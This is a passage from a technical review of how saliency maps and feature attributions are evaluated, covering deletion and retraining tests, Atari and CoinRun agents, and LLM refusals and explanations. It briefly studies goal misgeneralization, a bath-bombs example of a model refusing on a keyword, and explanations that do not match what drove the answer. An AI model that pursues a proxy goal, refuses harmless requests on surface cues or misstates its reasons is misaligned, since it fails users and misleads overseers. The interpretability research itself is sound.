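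| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The black fill was far darker than anything in the scans. Filling in random order already ruined the predictions, so a good ranking had little room to do better. In Poolpol and colleagues' figures, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods with every fill, and the differences between them were small compared with the uncertainty. The fill mainly changed how far the methods beat a random order, so the paper seems to overstate its effect when it says that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill.

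Poolpol and colleagues also found that a method does better when it explains the quantity the test records. Grad-CAM normally explains the score of one class. When they averaged its maps over all three classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, near the 0.512 for a random order.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem of unfamiliar inputs is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which has four steps:

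1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A sharp fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones can't replace. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using a ranking that deliberately put those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, even though the first features removed were useless. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

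On photographs, removing the pixels that gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest did no more damage than removing random pixels, and usually did less. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

Part of that success may come from the shape of the maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from photographs of birds. A retrained network still reached 71% accuracy when they chose the pixels at random, but only 28% when they removed a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice uses any information about a model, so a ROAR score depends heavily on whether the removed pixels are clumped together.

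Blurring a saliency map makes its top pixels clump together but can't add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version of the test designed to avoid some of its biases. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the squared and variance maps seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

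A more basic limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. A simplified version of an example from Song and colleagues shows that ROAR can penalise a faithful map. Each image has two independent black-or-white pixels, and the label is the colour of the first. A faulty network relies on the second pixel, so a faithful map marks the second pixel. After that pixel is removed, a retrained network can still predict the label perfectly from the first, so the faithful map gets the worst possible score. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the network does, gets the best possible score.

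The retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the network can recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

Completeness cannot replace any of these tests. Integrated Gradients is complete, but *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that it did poorly on ROAR, and Nguyen found that completeness was only weakly related to deletion results in a language model.

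ROAR would be hard to apply to the models in the earlier sections. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks in total. Training a large language model that many times would be impractical. Retraining a reinforcement-learning agent on altered frames would also produce a new policy that visits different states.

### Editing the game instead of the pixels

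Researchers often use saliency maps of single frames to support claims about an agent's strategy. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with a further experiment, and one of those experiments only collected more saliency maps. Some claims seemed impossible to test, such as that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

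They then tested three such claims with Toybox, a version of several Atari games whose state researchers can edit. Moving a wall of bricks this way produces a frame that the game could draw, but blurring a patch of pixels does not.

In Breakout, the claim was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels through the bricks. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks didn't restore the pattern.

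In the maze game Amidar, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died earlier, but the highlighting stayed close to the original pattern. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

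They also tested whether enemies in Amidar become more prominent on the saliency map as they approach the player. In 1,000 frames of normal play, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation in that direction ($-0.28$), although the paper reports no correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations for all five were close to zero.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool", good for suggesting hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour by themselves. Their experiments support this, but are weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful. An agent may depend on tunnels only on one side of the screen. A map that changes with the tunnel's position would then be correct, and the mistake would be the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

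The Amidar result is similar. Changing the score hurt the agent, so the map correctly highlighted it. The strength of the highlighting did not predict the loss of reward, but it measures an effect on the agent's output in one frame, whereas reward builds up over many. Some of the edits may also have confused the agent because they were unfamiliar, as black patches are to a classifier. A game never normally starts with a score of 3,000.

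### Gradient maps as a debugging tool

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They applied the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and several combinations to four kinds of agent playing Breakout and Seaquest, and judged the maps by watching videos. They preferred Guided Backpropagation because it highlighted most of the relevant objects steadily from frame to frame, and they found the plain gradient too noisy to be useful.

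The researchers' best evidence comes from bugs they found in their own programs. One agent scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, which seemed normal for its type. But the gradients in the part of the network that estimates value were strong and chaotic, and they traced this to a wrongly connected layer and an error in merging two parts of the network. In another agent, the gradients from the output were all zero because the upper layers weren't learning. After they replaced those layers, learning started immediately.

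These were good uses of gradients because the researchers could check the diagnosis by repairing the program. A zero gradient also needs little interpretation.

Rosynski and colleagues also claim that Guided Backpropagation doesn't act like an edge detector for agents, contrary to what Adebayo and colleagues found for classifiers. But their list of experiments includes no network with random weights, so they can't rule out that it does. The same problem affects their claim that one of their new methods can show whether an agent is learning, up to five times sooner than rewards can. The method's maps already showed recognizable objects after 325 episodes, but an untrained network might have produced similar maps.

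They also looked for a connection between the Grad-CAM maps and the chosen action. In Seaquest, they expected a map to emphasize a fish that the agent was about to attack or avoid, but they found no such pattern.

### Testing five methods on four agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) evaluated saliency maps with measurements instead of visual judgement. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and tested five methods on 1,000 states from each game. The methods were occlusion with square patches; Greydanus and colleagues' blur method; SARFA; RISE, which averages over many random masks; and LIME, which divides the frame into segments and fits a simple model to the effects of hiding them.

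Randomizing the weights changed most maps, as it should. The blur method's maps changed too little when only the output layer was random. Replacing the blur with black patches made no real difference, but scoring only the chosen action rather than all actions together largely solved the problem. This supports Puri and colleagues' objection that the blur method isn't specific to the chosen action. LIME's maps seemed to change too little on one similarity measure, probably because that measure detects edges and LIME's segments have the same edges whatever the weights are.

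For the insertion test, they started from a fully hidden frame and revealed 84 pixels at a time. They recorded either the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its value on the full frame, or its advantage. They hid pixels with black in one version and random noise in another, and included random maps for comparison. The table gives the results with black, where higher is better, and its LIME result is for one of the three variants they tested.

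| Game and score | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
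| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA was best for the advantage in every game except Breakout. Occlusion usually did well on the Q-value, which Huber and colleagues use to measure how well a map explains the agent's estimate of the state. They recommend occlusion or RISE for explaining that estimate and SARFA for explaining the choice of action. However, they define part of SARFA's formula differently from Puri and colleagues, in a way that would reverse its effect. If their program follows the printed formula, they tested a different method.

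Much of this ranking disappeared when the fill was random noise. Random maps beat all the methods for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues then changed how occlusion and SARFA hide pixels, using grey patches for one and noise for the other. Both methods then had some of the best scores with the noise fill, but fell to about the level of random maps with the black fill. A good insertion score therefore depends partly on whether the method and the test hide pixels in the same way.

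The size of the scores is another reason for caution. Random maps scored about 0.5 in three of the games, which suggests that the area is an average over the steps. If so, the score of 5.65 in Frostbite means that partly hidden frames had, on average, more than five times the Q-value of the full frame. Hiding most of the screen shouldn't increase the expected reward fivefold, so the network was probably responding strangely to unfamiliar frames.

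### Why the verdicts differ

The three papers on agents sound as if they disagree, but they tested different things.

| Paper | What it tested | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrey and colleagues | Claims that people base on maps | Edited game states | Maps suggest hypotheses but don't explain behaviour |
| Rosynski and colleagues | Usefulness for debugging | Visual judgement and repaired programs | Gradient maps are a powerful tool |
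| Huber and colleagues | Effect of highlighted pixels on the output | Random weights and insertion | The best method depends on the score and the fill |

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, and a developer does this when a strange map leads them to suspect a fault that they then find in the code. The actual disagreement is about Guided Backpropagation, and a test with random weights on the same agents would largely settle it.

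Newer work mostly supports the cautious conclusions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for agents as primarily an exploratory tool, and tries to make their use more systematic. In Kim and Park's 2026 robot experiments, the immediate change in an action predicted task success less well than rerunning the episode did, which fits the Amidar result. Poolpol and colleagues' results confirm that the fill matters. Yi and colleagues' token swaps showed that an image generator's attention map can outline an object that came from a different prompt.

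Hooker and colleagues' ranking of methods has held up less well because of the effect of blurring. Their result for Integrated Gradients also doesn't directly apply to language models, since the method usually beat random orderings in Nguyen's deletion tests, though those tests involved no retraining.

### A test for a sampled output

With a stochastic model, the analyst also has to separate the effect of removing a feature from the luck of the draw. Suppose a language model refused a request, and an attribution ranks four sentences of the prompt by how much they contributed to that refusal. A reasonable test would go as follows:

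1. Write down the question in advance. The score is the log-probability of the refusal that the model wrote. The four sentences are eligible, while the system prompt and the chat formatting stay fixed.
2. Delete the sentences one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and re-score the same refusal each time. This requires no new samples, so chance plays no part.
3. Repeat the test with a different kind of removal, such as replacing each sentence with a neutral one of similar length.
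4. Do the same for random orderings of the four sentences.
5. Randomize the model's last layers, recompute the attribution and check that it changes.

Suppose that deleting sentences A, B, C and D lowers the log-probability by 1, 8, 0 and 3, and that these effects simply add up. If the attribution ranks them B, D, A, C, and the analyst deletes them in that order, the total drop after each deletion is 8, 11, 12 and 12, an average of 10.75. A random ordering would average 7.5. This ranking is the best of the 24 possible, but a random guess would match it one time in 24, so the analyst needs to repeat the test on many prompts.

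The random orderings should also resemble the real one. If the features are single words and the top five form a phrase, the fair comparison is with other five-word phrases. Otherwise the attribution may outperform the random orderings only because its top words are next to each other, as happens with blurred maps on ROAR.

If the analyst instead wants to know how often the model refuses, the score is a rate, and they must generate new responses for every altered prompt. With 200 responses per prompt, a fall in the refusal rate from 60% to 52% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it could easily be chance.

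For an image generator, the analyst can start from the same random noise before and after changing the prompt, which removes one source of variation. The result then applies only to that noise, so the test needs many noise seeds, with the same set used for every version of the prompt. For an agent, the analyst can recompute the probability of the action it took without sampling. To test an effect on a whole episode, the analyst has to restart the environment from the same state and average over several runs.

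## What attributions reveal about a model's reasons

A deletion test can show that a model's refusal depended on one sentence of the prompt. People who ask why a model refused usually want to know more than that, such as whether the model recognized the request as dangerous, or whether it refused in order to prevent harm.

### Dependence, representation and purpose

Suppose a saliency map highlights the coin while a CoinRun agent runs towards it. A viewer might make any of the following claims based on the map, but each needs different evidence.

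| Claim | Evidence needed | What an attribution can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence: the output depended on the coin's pixels | The output changes when someone removes or alters the coin | Direct evidence, if the map is faithful |
| Representation: the network represents the object as a coin | An internal direction responds to coins anywhere but not to lookalikes, and editing it changes how the agent treats coins | Candidates for the direction |
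| Purpose: the agent acts in order to get the coin | The agent goes where the coin goes, even when everything that usually accompanies the coin stays put | A hypothesis to test |

An attribution can show that an output depended on a word without showing the model's reason for the output. Suppose a language model refuses to give a recipe for bath bombs but answers when the word "bombs" is deleted. The refusal depended on the word. If the model also refuses to explain why a film bombed at the box office, it is probably reacting to the word and not representing the request as dangerous.

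Claims about purpose are the hardest of these to support because they concern situations other than the one in the map. An agent that seeks the coin should change its route when the coin is moved, but a map explains the output only for a frame with the coin in one position.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

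The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin had some effect on their behavior. The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere.

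The researchers also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it too ran past coins that had been moved. It did so even though attributions of its value estimate had revealed a direction for coins, which showed that its network detected coins and that detecting one raised the estimate.

These findings are compatible. On the training levels, an agent that always ran right would still collect the reward shortly after a coin came into view. An accurate value estimate for that agent should therefore rise when a coin appears, even though the coin doesn't affect where the agent goes.

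The researchers then applied Hilton and colleagues' factorized-activation interface to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. They found several directions that responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, rather than one direction for coins. In one episode, the value estimate rose far more when the wall at the end came into view than when the coin did.

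A commenter objected that the same altered levels were used both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. If the coin direction contributed less on those levels, the factorization might have left it out even though it still had some effect. Choosing the directions on ordinary levels and computing attributions on the altered ones would test this. The commenter also pointed out that an attribution could be weaker either because the early layers respond less to a coin in an unusual place or because the later layers give that response less weight. The altered levels also came from a newer version of the game, without the grey squares that the original draws in a corner of the frame, so they differed from the ordinary levels in more than the coin's position.

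A simpler comparison does not require choosing directions. Langosco and colleagues computed the value estimate for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Plain gradient maps of the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which suggested that the agent might be trying to reach the wall.

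To test whether the agent was aiming for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent with that goal should stop there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, although the value estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The gradient map was thus a good guide to the value estimate but a bad guide to the policy. The value estimate and the policy can differ because the agent uses the estimate only in training, not to choose actions.

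"Move right" is the best remaining description of what the policy does, though more experiments could overturn it. The evidence is good because the researchers separated things that always occurred together in training, first by moving the coin away from the wall and then by letting the agent go past the wall.

Editing a network's activations can provide similar evidence, but it needs the same care. In a maze with several freely accessible keys, one agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. When researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key in 94% and still navigated competently. Setting activations to zero in the region around the blue key also kept the agent away from that key, but it did so by changing which places the agent visited, not which key it pursued. When the researchers shuffled the keys, the agent avoided the region whatever was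 there.

### Two models with the same attribution

An attribution can also fail to show how the output would respond to a small change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) under two assumptions. The first is that the method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are. Linearity implies that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that bend several times, as the class of neural networks easily does.

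A small example shows why the method fails. Take a single feature $t$ with baseline 0 and input 2, and two models:

$$f(t) = t, \qquad g(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & \text{if } t \le 1 \\ 4 - t & \text{if } t > 1 \end{cases}$$

Both models score 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to be $2 - 0 = 2$ in both. But raising $t$ from 2 to 2.1 raises $f$ to 2.1 and lowers $g$ to 1.9. Adding functions of other features to the models doesn't change this, because linearity keeps the attribution to $t$ at 2. Methods that average over many baselines have the same problem, since a few more bends can give both models the same average score.

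Anyone who judges from the attribution alone must give the same verdict on both models, and will be wrong about one of them. The theorems show more generally that, in the worst case, such a judge's rates of correctly detecting a rise and correctly ruling one out add up to at most 1, which is no better than guessing. The same limit applies to identifying spurious features and to recourse, which means finding changes that would reverse a decision, such as the rejection of a loan application.

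These worst-case results prove that such pairs of models exist, not that trained networks are usually like $g$. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report results close to random guessing on real data, so the problem isn't confined to functions designed to cause it.

The theorems don't apply to plain gradients, because gradients aren't complete. In the example, the gradients are $+1$ for $f$ and $-1$ for $g$, which correctly predicts the effect of a small change. They are less reliable for larger changes. Lowering $t$ from 2 to 0.5 would raise $g$ to 3.5 if the slope stayed the same, but the actual value is 1.5.

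The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then querying the model. For example, someone who wants to know whether a higher income would reverse a loan decision can raise the income in the input and run the model again. Once the question is defined, according to the paper, repeated evaluations of this kind can outperform more complex attribution methods. Many runs take little compute for a small classifier and much more for long responses from a large language model, but a narrow question, such as whether one sentence caused one refusal, needs only a few runs.

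Two other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions if the features include one correlated group, and that scoring whole groups avoids the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features. Suppose two columns of a table are near copies, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A faithful ranking has to differ between the models, so it isn't stable. This matters for claims about a dataset or about models in general, but a ranking meant to explain one particular model should change when the model does.

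### Cues that nobody suspects

Analysts often hope attributions will reveal a cue they hadn't thought of, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in a single class of the training images: a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

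To check whether a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They labeled the model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the cue, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then measured how closely each saliency map resembled a map that highlights only the cue. The table gives the results for the tag. A score of 1 would mean the two maps are identical.

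| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both for models that relied on it and for models that ignored it, and for dogs the two kinds of model were hardly distinguishable. With the plain gradient, the model that ignored the tag even had the higher score. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blurred background.

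Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on images without the tag, to represent an analyst who doesn't know about it. They concluded that the maps gave no sign of the problem. Their numbers are less clear, because the similarity for hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except Guided Backpropagation. That is weak on their own scale, so the maps of the two models did differ. But two normal models might differ as much, and an analyst usually has no normal model for comparison. Even if the analyst noticed a difference, a map of an image without the tag can't highlight the tag.

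In a further experiment, 200 people rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible cues, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 among people who saw only its predictions. A warning left both medians unchanged. Only the group that received a warning and saw scores for named concepts instead of saliency maps rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2.

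The paper's guidance is correspondingly narrow. It advises anyone who suspects a visible cue to compute attributions on images that contain it, for the class it goes with. A more direct test at that point is to add the cue to other images and count how many predictions change, which is how the researchers sorted their models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation when the cue is unknown. Its full title is more optimistic, claiming that some of them may be effective.

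### Whether stated reasons match attributions

A language model can also explain its answer in words. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured whether such explanations depend on the same parts of a question as the answers do:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and an attribution method scores each token of the question by its contribution to the answer's log-probability.
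2. The model writes five explanations of its answer, and the same method scores the question's tokens for each explanation.
3. A rank correlation compares the two sets of scores.

The tests used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. The average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME, which hides random sets of tokens, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients. The correlation was about the same for right and wrong answers.

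They then trained the models for better agreement. For each question, they used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the explanation with the highest correlation more probable relative to the one with the lowest. With LIME, the larger Llama model's average correlation on one dataset rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The paper also reports a 92.6% improvement for the worst explanations on another dataset, but their correlation rose from −0.019 to 0.018, so they still had almost no relationship to the answers. For a Qwen model, the worst explanations barely changed, from 0.1083 to 0.1087. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the best explanations made agreement worse, lowering the larger Llama model's average from 0.18 to 0.11.

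Training with one attribution method mostly didn't improve agreement measured with another. LIME and Integrated Gradients also ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would match equally often, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. They argue that the training doesn't merely exploit quirks of one method, because a second measure of similarity also improved. However, that measure uses the same attribution scores, so it isn't an independent check.

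These attributions cover only the question, which avoids what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, but they can't establish that an explanation is true. An explanation that begins "The word 'sails' played no part in my choice" depends heavily on the word "sails" in the question. If the answer also depended on it, the correlation could be high even though the explanation is false. A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because an explanation contains many words that have little to do with the reason it gives. To test a stated reason, an analyst can change the fact the model cites and see whether the answer changes.

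### Graphs of internal features

An attribution from the prompt to the output leaves out the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to show some of those steps. The researchers first build a replacement model, in which a more interpretable cross-layer transcoder replaces the multi-layer perceptrons and is trained to approximate them. Multi-layer perceptrons are the parts of a language model that process each token's vector between attention layers. The transcoder's units serve as features, and researchers try to label each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

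For a given prompt, the graph connects the prompt's tokens to the active features, the features to each other, and the features to the output. Each connection has a weight that measures how much its starting point contributes to its endpoint. Suppose a prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo. A token map might highlight "currency" and "Oslo". A graph could also show an intermediate feature for Norway, which would suggest that the model first identifies the country and then its currency.

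Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers need to test it on the original model. In the Oslo example, they could suppress the activity that represents Norway and add the activity that normally represents Japan. If the graph is right, the original model should answer "yen". If the answer stays "krone", the model has another route to it, or the label is wrong. Hilton and colleagues tested their "buzzsaw" direction in a similar way, by removing it.

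*Circuit Tracing* applied the method to simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), they found that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. A map of the prompt's words couldn't provide this evidence about representation, because the words differ between languages.

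Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced tools for making these graphs with open-weight models, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps. The graph has no labelled feature for anything the replacement model fails to reproduce. This gap can matter even when an intervention has the expected effect. For example, the CoinRun agent could still partly detect buzzsaws after the edit.

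A graph that passes such checks can support claims about what the model represents and what its output depends on for one prompt, but claims about purpose require tests on other prompts. For example, if a graph for a refusal contains a feature for danger, researchers should test whether the model also refuses dangerous requests in unfamiliar wording and answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

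### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of these criticisms. They argue that maps are useful for deciding which experiments to run because they are much faster to produce than experiments. A gradient map takes one backward pass, whereas building a new version of a game can take days. Atrey and colleagues hold a similar view and regard maps as exploratory tools.

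The permeable wall example shows that a gradient map can be useful even when the most natural conclusion from it is wrong. The maps highlighted the wall, and when the researchers tested whether the agent was trying to reach it, they found that the policy and the value estimate had learned different things.

How well the argument works depends on how much work it takes to check a false lead. Adding a tag to a few hundred X-rays is easy, so an analyst can follow up many suspicious highlights. But testing a claim about an agent's long-term strategy may require a new environment.

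Saliency maps also restrict which hypotheses people think of, because they can only highlight what is in the input. They can't show a tag that is missing from the images someone inspects. In CoinRun, the explanation that best fits the policy is "move right", which no heatmap over the pixels could have highlighted because it is a direction, not an object in the frame.
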